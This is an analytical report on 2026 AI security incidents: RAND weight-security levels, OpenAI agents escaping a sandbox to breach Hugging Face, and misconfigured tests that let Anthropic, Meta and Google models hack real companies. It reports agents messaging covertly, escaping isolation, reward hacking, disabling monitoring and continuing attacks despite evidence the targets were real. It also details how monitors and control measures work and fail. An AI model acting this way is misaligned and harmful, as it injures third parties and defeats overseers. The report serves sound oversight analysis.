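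A cap does not protect know-how, which is what the OpenAI hacker took. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues write in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, computing needs halve three times in two years, so someone who steals two years' worth of ideas can reach the same performance with an eighth of the computing power. A company's ideas are recorded in its code, documents and chats, and employees who know them can give one away in conversation.

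Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore recommend compartmentalisation, or dividing up knowledge so that few people have all of it. A forum where everyone discusses the latest work spreads that knowledge, although it probably also helps them do the work. The trade-off is harder than it is for weights, because a company can restrict access to a weights file without stopping its researchers from talking to each other.

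A company may reasonably protect its weights more strongly than its ideas, an option that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include. They add that protecting the ideas well requires protecting the weights well, because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by which attackers a system could probably stop. From SL3 up, it also asks for several independent layers of security in case one fails.

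| Level | Attackers it should stop | Independent layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs, including many hobbyist hackers | No number given |
| SL2 | Professionals who make opportunistic or moderate efforts | No number given |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, and insiders such as disgruntled employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups, in most of their standard operations | 4 |
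| SL5 | The most capable states, in most of their top-priority operations | 8 |

If each layer stops 90% of attempts, two layers let through one attempt in a hundred and four let through one in ten thousand. These figures hold only if the layers fail independently. An employee whose job already gives them access past three of the four layers has to get past only one, and succeeds one time in ten.

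SL2 does not cover insiders, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company could meet SL2 and still lose its weights to an employee like Ding. SL2 does include a review of vendors' security, which is where the restriction on Mythos seems to have failed.

The known intruders, who include a lone hacker, an employee and members of an online forum, all seem to belong in the first three rows. This is weak evidence that states have left AI companies alone, because a company is least likely to notice attacks by the most capable states.

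RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that developing the measures it requires might take about five years. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* now gives a first version of detailed requirements. Experts mostly agreed with RAND about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

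### Which attackers the companies leave out

A company that chooses a security level also chooses which attackers it will not try to stop. In its September 2025 framework, Google DeepMind recommended roughly SL2 for models that could significantly help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Zhang quotes the company's reasoning that such models would most help "low to medium resourced actors", who are unlikely to threaten the models' weights as seriously as the groups in RAND's third category, which SL3 is meant to stop.

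This assumes that the thief and the eventual user are the same person. A criminal group with no interest in biology could steal the weights and sell them, and whoever posted LLaMA's weights made them available to any amateur with a suitable computer. The relevant attackers are all the people who could steal the model and might pass it on, a much larger group than those who would use it to make a weapon.

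xAI made a stronger claim in August 2025, when it wrote that its security was sufficient to keep a motivated attacker without state backing from stealing critical information about its models. That would be roughly SL3, if xAI counts its own employees among those attackers.

Anthropic narrowed its security standard shortly before the company had to meet it. Under its policy, a model that might substantially help people make biological or similar weapons needed protections called ASL-3. The security protections were meant to stop most attackers, including the company's own employees, from stealing the model's weights. They were not meant to stop states that specifically targeted Anthropic. In a version of the policy dated 14 May 2025, Anthropic also excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning employees who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request more access. Eight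 days later, it released Claude Opus 4 and announced that the ASL-3 protections were in place.

Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, objected that Anthropic had quietly lowered the requirement at the last minute to meet it. Anthropic described the change as minor.

Whether it was minor depends largely on how many employees the exception covers, which outsiders don't know. Anthropic can closely watch ten engineers, but if the exception covers several hundred, the standard no longer applies to many of the people best placed to steal the model. Some of RAND's experts insisted that a company can't secure its weights unless it cuts authorised access to a few dozen people at most, while others said such a cut was unnecessary, unworkable or not worthwhile.

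There is a case for the narrower standard, because it is very hard to stop an employee whose job is to work with the weights, and a limited promise is more useful than a broad one that the company breaks. But Anthropic could have released the model and said that it had not yet met the original standard, which would have shown readers how far its security fell short. Instead, Anthropic changed the standard first, which allowed it to announce that it had met the standard. On paper, the revised standard falls somewhere between SL2 and SL3.

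Outsiders can compare such documents but have few ways to check what level a company has reached. The closest thing to an independent assessment is Lisa Thiergart's informal estimate in her talk *Security*. She thought that most frontier companies were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that a few might have begun parts of SL4. She stressed that this was her own estimate and that the companies don't state their levels publicly.

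If Thiergart is right, most of these companies can probably stop an opportunistic professional, but not reliably a criminal syndicate or a determined employee. A test that RAND requires for SL3 would give better evidence. In it, an elite outside team with access to the system's design and code attacks the system and tests what an insider could do. A company could publish whether the team reached the weights without revealing the team's methods.

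## OpenAI's missed warnings before the Hugging Face breach

A company that tests dangerous models has to contain them as well as protect them from theft. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing left their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. About six weeks earlier, some OpenAI staff had seen models accessing the internet without permission.

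The models were working on their own through ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of them, but a research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage. Nobody had told either model to attack another company.

The outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, looked at the models' behaviour, so information about OpenAI's decisions comes mainly from OpenAI itself. In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its shorter post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), uses "should have" instead of "could have".

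### What staff knew and decided

In May, agents in training discovered they could leave each other messages on an internal service that supplied them with software. OpenAI had intended many of them to work separately and without the internet. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the service for messages, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI has not named the team, and its account describes no response.

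OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says the company won't release a model at the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. It requires safeguards during development only at the next threshold, Critical. The research model was not for release, so these rules did not require safeguards in the tests unless OpenAI had rated the model Critical. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework for California and the EU, but it kept the *Preparedness Framework* as the basis for managing the most serious risks.

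OpenAI finds out whether a model is Critical by testing it, so the first tests of a more capable model take place before the rule can apply. The company could close this gap by treating every new model as Critical until the tests show otherwise.

On 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the message board and moving through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. In *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, Sabin (2026) counts this among several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

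OpenAI has not explained the advice. One plausible reason is that a test of hacking skills sets off alarms meant to detect hackers, so the alert may have looked like a false alarm once the staff traced it to the test. But they had also found agents acting outside their tasks, so tracing the alert to the test did not mean the activity was harmless.

The staff may have had no rule for when to escalate a warning or stop a run. OpenAI had an incident response plan, but after the breach it promised to specify which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who may stop a run, so the plan had presumably been unclear on these points. Without a rule, many people on call would let a colleague's experiment continue, because stopping it causes immediate, visible disruption, while the harm from letting it run is uncertain.

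Late on 4 July, the agents overloaded the shared service and it went down. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt it and blocked the routes they had used. On 6 July it reported the flaw to the software's developer. OpenAI repaired the compromised server quickly and fairly thoroughly. But on-call responders had identified the message board eight days earlier, and according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about it or see why it mattered.

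OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. That decision is harder to defend than the advice of 27 June, because by then the company knew that agents in this same test had taken over an internal service. OpenAI could have asked then why they had done so and whether they would try again. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again.

Stopping the run in June would probably not have been enough. The shutdown of 5 July was more drastic than ending a single run, but agents still got out within about a day of the restart. OpenAI needed a condition for resuming the tests, such as having an explanation of the agents' behaviour or a monitor that would catch it.

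The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI realised its models were involved. The following day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI discovered its part in the breach only because the agents had also attacked its internal systems. A security alert went off at 12:03 on 19 July, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and gained administrator access to a research cluster. On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced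 two of them after the attack. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, the company might have taken longer to find out. But Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI service during its investigation, so it might have made the connection itself.

### Trust in isolation

OpenAI deliberately ran the tests without some of its usual safeguards. A filter that blocks hacking would also hide how well a model can hack, so switching the filters off was reasonable. But it left OpenAI relying heavily on the sandbox.

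Agents in the sandbox needed to install software, so OpenAI connected them to a shared service that could reach the internet. The company had tested this arrangement before the incident. Such a test shows that a sandbox withstood the people or models that attacked it at the time, but a more capable model may find a weakness they missed.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym to learn how good the models were at breaking software, and only software separated the models from the rest of the network. OpenAI therefore could not know before the test whether the sandbox was strong enough. In that position, a company should assume that the model will do well on the test.

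The shared service was also a source of common-cause failure. OpenAI wanted to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but the agents got around both restrictions by misusing the same service. If each agent had had its own copy of the service, a break-in would still have been possible, but agents would have found it harder to share what they discovered. In its technical report, OpenAI concluded that controls have to be independent of one another and that no single control should be considered fully robust.

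Of the causes Schuett listed, reliance on a single measure fits this case well. His other example, failing to anticipate that someone will deliberately get around a safeguard, fits the planning of the tests but not the decision of 7 July, because the agents had already done so by then.

### Safeguards missing from the tests

After the breach, OpenAI checked what its existing safeguards would have done:

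| Safeguard | Where OpenAI used it | In the July tests | What OpenAI found afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filters against dangerous hacking requests | Products | Off | They would have flagged the models' answers as unsafe |
| Product instructions and surrounding software | Products | A lighter, generic version | They can cut attacks on systems outside the task to under 1% of the earlier rate |
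| A second model that reviews risky actions | Codex, its coding product | Absent | It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested |
| Monitors that read the models' written reasoning | Most internal coding work and many training runs | Absent | The August version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach |

These safeguards differ in how much they would have interfered with the test. Filters would have ruined it. Instructions to stay within bounds might have lowered the scores somewhat, since a cautious model may avoid unusual but legitimate methods. OpenAI could have used a monitor without changing the measurement, because a monitor only reads what a model writes and alerts a person.

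The absence of monitors is therefore the hardest of the four to justify. OpenAI had already built monitors and was using them elsewhere, mostly on agents that helped its employees write code. Those agents probably posed less danger than the unmonitored one, which was told to break into software with its filters off.

Cost may have played a part. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use. That would be expensive across all of a company's research, but OpenAI could have started with its hacking tests, which are a small part of its research.

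The hundredfold reduction from product instructions is impressive, but OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and the reduction wouldn't guarantee safety when many agents run at once. California alleges that about 700 agents took part in the attack, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. A hundredth of that is seven, and one agent that finds a way out can post it for the rest. The number might have fallen even further, though, because many agents joined in only after reading others' messages, and fewer agents would have been posting them.

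### Information that stopped halfway

By 5 July, people at OpenAI had collectively seen most of the evidence they needed to recognize that models were repeatedly working together to get around their restrictions. An internal team had seen the message board and the forbidden internet access, on-call staff had seen agents moving through the network, and the people repairing the service had found that agents controlled it. The leaders who handled the incident in July apparently knew only some of this, and they treated the incident as a compromised server.

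OpenAI's explanation is that such behaviour doesn't always fit its usual categories of safety and security incidents. A security engineer who finds an intruder on a server removes the intruder and repairs the flaw. An alignment researcher, who studies whether models do what their developers intend, would also ask what in the model's training caused the behaviour and whether it would recur. The repair of 5 and 6 July fixed the flaw without settling those questions, and the same research model went back to the same test.

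This is partly what Schuett calls a gap in risk coverage, because no team clearly owned the problem. An alert went off on 27 June and the responders traced it, so a better monitor would not have closed the gap. OpenAI could have tried a simple remedy by asking anyone who opened an incident to look for earlier ones involving the same service. If the responders' findings from 27 June were on file, the leaders would then have learned about the message board on 5 July.

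### Tasks no model had solved

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. The test's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible. During the breach, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

The unsolved tasks make up only 22% of the test. A task in that group was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as one that some model had solved:

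(93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

The agents had far more time to reason than customers' agents get, and they rarely gave up. The longer they worked, the more likely they were to start probing the sandbox and find the board. Many then looked for the answers elsewhere, including on Hugging Face.

Training had probably made this worse. OpenAI reviewed old records after the breach and found that, during one training run, agents had increasingly probed their surroundings when the proper tools were missing or broken. Some succeeded that way and received a reward. One agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it and got full credit.

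Removing the 198 tasks would have reduced this pressure, but a test made up only of tasks that earlier models have solved can't show that a new model is better. OpenAI now rewards models for recognising that a task is broken and for stopping safely. It could also have watched these runs more closely, since its records already showed which tasks no model had solved.

### The employees' emails

On 29 September, Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman of The New York Times reported that two employees had warned top executives months before the breach. The employees wrote in emails seen by the newspaper that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint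 of the article. The employees said no extra security measures followed.

Two employees also told the newspaper that staff had raised such concerns for months, and that the company had dismissed them or acted too slowly. They said Greg Brockman, the president, and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He said it kept improving its practices but recognised "a need to move faster", and that it had slowed some development and was strengthening security in research and testing. In his quoted reply, he doesn't deny that the emails were sent or that executives answered them in this way.

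This warning was more useful than the testers' vague unease before the GPT-4o update, because the employees pointed to missing monitoring in tests, which OpenAI named as a contributing factor after the breach. Here too, outsiders don't know how many similar warnings were false alarms, but this one was easy to check, since an executive only had to ask which tests had monitors.

The newspaper's account warrants some caution because the employees are anonymous and the newspaper, as it disclosed, is suing OpenAI over copyright. The emails are good evidence that someone gave the warning, but weaker evidence of why the company resumed testing on 7 July, because they date from months earlier and concern other decisions.

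Outside researchers had a similar experience. In July the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into OpenAI's systems, and Stuckey called it "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Pusateri said OpenAI acted immediately on flaws that outside researchers reported.

Marcus (2026), a longtime critic of AI companies, predicted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* that the story would be the first exhibit if anyone sued. He also called for OpenAI's management to be replaced.

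### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI's first changes, announced on 18 August, dealt with the missing monitors and the advice of 27 June. Monitoring now covers all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. After receiving a severe alert, responders have 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity.

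This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. It would probably have required the responders on 27 June to pause the run, since they had confirmed that the alert was real. On 19 July, agents read the stored secrets more than two and a half hours after the alert, so a pause after 30 minutes could have prevented that if the responders had stopped the right runs.

In its 26 August report, OpenAI promised to decide which teams must join the response to such an incident and who may stop a run or approve a restart. Who approves a restart matters a great deal, because the agents escaped so soon after 7 July.

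At the end of September, OpenAI issued guidelines for reinforcement learning. They recommend checking training tasks for flaws, penalising models that exploit the test environment, and keeping records that nobody can alter, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI said it aspires to build up to safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. It acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

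In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central stop system described in *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). Every research job that uses agents needs an approved safety case and a number, and the computers that run the models check with Control Room whether the job may continue. Within 35 seconds of a stop order, the job can no longer get output from the model. If Control Room breaks down, all jobs lose access. OpenAI put the switch in this central layer because researchers keep changing the code of individual experiments and could easily break a safeguard there.

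On 18 November 2026, OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* how these measures fit together. It wrote that the Hugging Face incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone. The company now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models continuously try to break out of its research systems. A model must also pass a safety review before each new stage, from research to employee use to public release.

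OpenAI still depends heavily on sandboxing and monitoring during training, because it cannot yet be confident how a model will behave at that stage. The monitors work partly by reading a model's written reasoning, so they are more reliable when a model writes down what it intends to do. OpenAI found that the agents in July wrote very openly about their intentions, even about their attempts to fool the test's automatic grader. A future model may not write down its intentions, and if it could also break out of a sandbox, it would defeat both safeguards.

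### A replay and a real escape

OpenAI tested its new monitors by running the recorded activity from July through them. The monitors would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI published the result on 29 October, but Diario TI's *OpenAI* points out that nobody has published an independent validation of it.

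The replay was worth doing because a failure would have been alarming. But OpenAI already knew what had happened, and while investigating the incident it had improved a monitor's ability to recognise this kind of behaviour. If the replay used the improved monitor, passing is weaker evidence that the monitoring works. The result also doesn't show how the monitors would handle a new kind of escape, or how often they raise false alarms.

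OpenAI has partly allowed for unfamiliar behaviour. Lightweight classifiers scan each model's internal activity for worrying patterns and pass anything suspicious to more thorough reviewers. Because the classifiers might miss a new kind of misbehaviour, OpenAI also sends the reviewers a random 5% of what the classifiers let through. Misbehaviour that the classifiers miss has only a 5% chance of reaching a reviewer if it happens once, but a 92% chance of doing so at least once if it happens 50 times and the samples are independent. The random check is therefore better at finding persistent misbehaviour than a single disastrous act.

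The replay also tests detection more than response. OpenAI's responders had an alert on 27 June and understood much of what it meant, but they let the run continue.

An incident on 20 September is better evidence, because OpenAI did not know about it in advance. A research model in training found a fault in the network settings and reached the internet, despite the security measures introduced since July. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

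The response seems to have been slower than the detection. California alleges in its lawsuit that nothing stopped the run automatically and that it continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. That is still shorter than the five and a half hours of 19 July. But if the allegation is true and the 30-minute rule applied, staff exceeded the limit by about an hour and a half. In that case, the rule would have been sound as written, but staff would have failed to follow it.

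Control Room can only partly solve this problem. It ends a run's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but most of the two hours may have passed before anyone gave that order. OpenAI could stop runs sooner by letting the monitors halt them automatically and having people decide whether to restart them. False alarms would then interrupt more research, which is easier to accept if an interrupted run can resume where it stopped.

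Two successes are also weak evidence, because a monitor that catches only half of all escapes would have a one-in-four chance of catching both the replay and the September incident. DT Next reports that a retrospective review found other cases of unauthorised internet access that had gone undetected. Any that happened while the new monitors were running would be direct evidence against them.

Tests by people trying to get around the monitors would reveal more. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's safety systems and found several weaknesses, according to РБК-Украина's *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри*.

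### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested its models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). He accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, in part by misleading people about how safely it operated.

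CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports Bonta's allegation that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping, although it had assured the public that it ran its tests under strict controls and constant oversight. In his statement, he called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI" that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. The known chronology supports the claim that the company missed signs, but it is harder to show that it knowingly ignored them, because the people who made the 7 July decision may not have had all the information.

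According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 of these incidents. Not all were necessarily successful attacks, and some may have been minor. If the figures are right, the company's public reports covered only about a third of the incidents.

Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That would be a serious weakness in a company that now depends so much on monitors.

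Pusateri responded that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address its models' misbehaviour, and would keep working with the attorney general. Other companies have had similar incidents, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI ran these tests without monitors or resumed them on 7 July.

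The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company of this size. The court might count violations differently, but an order to change OpenAI's practices would probably affect the company far more than the penalties.

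The allegations remain unproven, and by 17 November no court had ruled on them.

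## Misconfigured security tests at Anthropic, Meta and Google

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests for similar incidents, and within a day it had found three cases in which Claude had got into real organisations' computers. Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had done the same. Somebody had left these three companies' tests connected to the internet, so the models didn't have to break out of a sandbox.

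The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to retrieve secret information from a made-up company's network. Anthropic had told Claude that the network was simulated and that it had no internet access.

### Anthropic's four cases

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, covers a review of 141,006 test runs and describes three incidents, the earliest from April. In the most serious one, four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from one organisation and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software online for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, including one at a security company, and the model used what it obtained there to get further into that company's systems. In the third, an unreleased research model broke into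 one company's application.

Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, the Israeli security contractor that had built the tests. It added that both companies could have caught the problem by checking the connections beforehand and watching the logs during the runs.

Anthropic's first search missed a fourth case because the AI agent it used overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found the transcripts in August while collecting records for METR, which is to investigate independently. The case dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and the same contractor. In a letter of 2 September, Congressman Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not fully answered whether the first three cases were the only ones.

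Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. The search found the four known cases again and no others as serious. Finding the known cases again is some evidence that the search works, but it could still have missed a case of a different kind.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the cases closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. It now says it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude wrote. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the record and made it clearer that the systems were real, the model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames the models' biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the open connection, though it still believes that properly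 isolated tests would have prevented all four cases.

### Meta, OpenAI and Google

Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had broken into another company's systems. In *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, Gold (2026) quotes Meta blaming "a misconfiguration by Irregular" and promising a full retrospective, but the quoted statement gives no date for the test. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reports that it changed the hacked company's internal systems. According to Calcalist, Meta learned of the breach only when Irregular told it.

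Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July that a model had got into a real website in one of its tests. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on 4 August and said it was separate from the Hugging Face breach.

Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May. Irregular told Google about the breaches in late July, but Google said nothing publicly until The Wall Street Journal asked about them in September, according to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026). Google argued that it did not need to disclose the breaches because the model did no damage and stopped each time it recognised a real company. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) also reports that Gemini retrieved no information.

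Google compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its software. The comparison is poor because a company that offers a bug bounty has invited people to look. Google did inform the three companies and the federal authorities, which matters more to the victims than a public announcement.

Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that "the model acted appropriately", but three stops are weak evidence of reliable behaviour, because a model that stops 80% of the time would stop in all three cases about half the time. Anthropic's research model also stopped once it recognised that its target was real, but it continued the attack in most of the reruns that Anthropic started from earlier points.

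### Irregular's explanation

In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published on 14 August, Irregular traces the problem to a single scenario. Its engineers had invented a company name that happened to match a little-known real domain, and because the internet was available, some models targeted the real domain. Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. It typically has 48 to 72 hours for a round of tests that includes thousands of simulations.

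In November its chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. He said staff had not set up the isolation as intended, and that the fix was straightforward and took less than a day.

The matching name explains only some of the cases. Anthropic's first three cases each involved a different scenario, and it reports a matching name in only one. They have the open connection in common. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". He also pointed out that the account contains no dates and nothing an outsider could check.

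Irregular wrote that it had waited for public comments "from all relevant customers", but Google did not confirm its case for another five weeks. Earlier in August, Irregular had declined to say whether other clients were affected, although it had already told Google (The Record, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Irregular may have owed its client confidentiality, but as a result the public knew of only three of the four affected companies.

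Irregular's tests produced all four of Anthropic's cases, the Meta and Google cases, and one of OpenAI's. Two other episodes that summer occurred outside Irregular's tests. OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face from a sandbox that OpenAI ran itself. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave models internet access in tests, and some of them then acted against real outside services.

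### How one setting left a risk unguarded

An attack on a network that contains only made-up companies hurts nobody. An AI company that is sure its test network is like this can reasonably switch off the filters that block hacking. It has little reason to watch every run live, and it doesn't need to tell the model which outside systems to leave alone if the model can't reach any. Anthropic ran the tests without its usual filters, generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards, and set no limits on where Claude could look for the secret.

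Each of these choices relied on the tests being isolated. When the connection was open, the tests became attacks on real organisations with almost nothing to stop them, and they looked no different to staff. A risk register would have listed the likelihood of harm to outsiders as about zero, and therefore no safeguard against it.

Telling Claude that it had no internet access probably made things worse, because it gave the model a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. Anthropic now wants testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead, which still applies if internet access is left on by mistake.

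Isolating a hacking test is a sound design, but staff failed to carry it out, and relying on the isolation without checking that it was in place was a design flaw. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic concedes that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", which is one of the causes Schuett listed. The misunderstanding also resembles what he calls a gap in risk coverage, since neither company made sure the network was closed.

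Trying to load an outside web page before a test would have taken little effort and revealed the open connection at once. Reading a sample of transcripts would probably have missed the attacks on real organisations, because they were rare. There were six in the 141,006 runs that Anthropic first reviewed, so someone who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one.

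Irregular argues that monitoring is hard because the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity. This plausibly explains why nobody noticed that a model was attacking the wrong target, but it doesn't explain well why nobody noticed the internet traffic. An isolated test should have no internet traffic apart from the link to the model.

### Months without anyone noticing

The one test with deliberate internet access had by far the shortest delay:

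| Test | Internet access | When it happened | When someone noticed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, fourth case | Open by mistake | January | After staff found the missed transcripts in August |
| Anthropic, first three cases | Open by mistake | April or later | 23 to 24 July |
| Google | Open by mistake | May | By late July |
| UK AI Security Institute | Open on purpose | From 25 July | 28 July |

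According to OpenAI, the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The staff knew the connection was open, which was probably one reason they were watching it.

Until someone fixes the wrong setting, every new model that goes through the test can do more harm. Suppose a contractor runs 20,000 simulations a month (an invented figure) and 1 in 10,000 ends in a real breach. The contractor should expect 0.2 breaches if someone notices after three days, and 14 if it takes seven months. If someone had caught the January case that month and closed the connection in all of Irregular's tests, the later cases at Anthropic and Google would probably not have happened.

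The victims also lose time. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected the intrusions, so they had no reason to replace stolen credentials or look for damage. Anthropic was still trying to contact the third.

Casar wrote that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would have caught the cases. The timing supports him, because Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI's announcement. He also asked who, if anyone, had been responsible for reviewing the network logs.

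### Three safeguards and one shared fault

Suppose a test has three safeguards, and each fails 1 time in 10. If they fail independently, all three fail together 1 time in 1,000:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Now add a shared fault that has a 5% chance of disabling all three at once. The safeguards can still fail by coincidence in the other 95% of cases, so the total is:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051

That is about 1 in 20, or 51 times the original figure. The original calculation assumed the failures were independent, but a common cause can make them happen together.

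Making the three safeguards more reliable hardly helps, because the shared fault can still disable them all. If each failed on its own only 1 time in 100, all three would fail by coincidence in one test in a million, but the total chance of all three failing would still be about 1 in 20. Adding a fourth safeguard that the shared fault can't disable helps much more. Even if it fails 1 time in 10, it reduces the chance that every safeguard fails to about 1 in 200.

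Testing the safeguards one at a time may not reveal the shared fault. Suppose each fails 1 time in 10, with half of its failures caused by the shared fault and half by its own defects. Each would have the expected 10% failure rate when tested separately, but all three would fail together about 1 time in 20. To detect this, someone has to check how often the safeguards fail on the same occasion.

### Was Irregular the shared fault?

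Irregular confirmed on 18 September that the breaches at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were part of the same issue, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.

Sharing a contractor makes companies more likely to be affected at the same time, but it doesn't necessarily make failures more frequent. If four companies use four contractors, and each contractor has a 5% chance of making such an error in a year, all four companies are affected in the same year once in 160,000 years. With one shared contractor, this happens once in 20 years. The average number of companies affected is 0.2 a year in both cases, and the chance that at least one company has a breach is higher with separate contractors, about 19% rather than 5%.

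The shared contractor also helped the warning spread. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. But one company's clean record gives little reassurance to others that use the same contractor, since the same error could go unnoticed at all of them. Companies may find it hard to avoid sharing a contractor. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026) reports CNBC's assessment that few organisations can run such advanced tests, among them Irregular, METR and Apollo Research.

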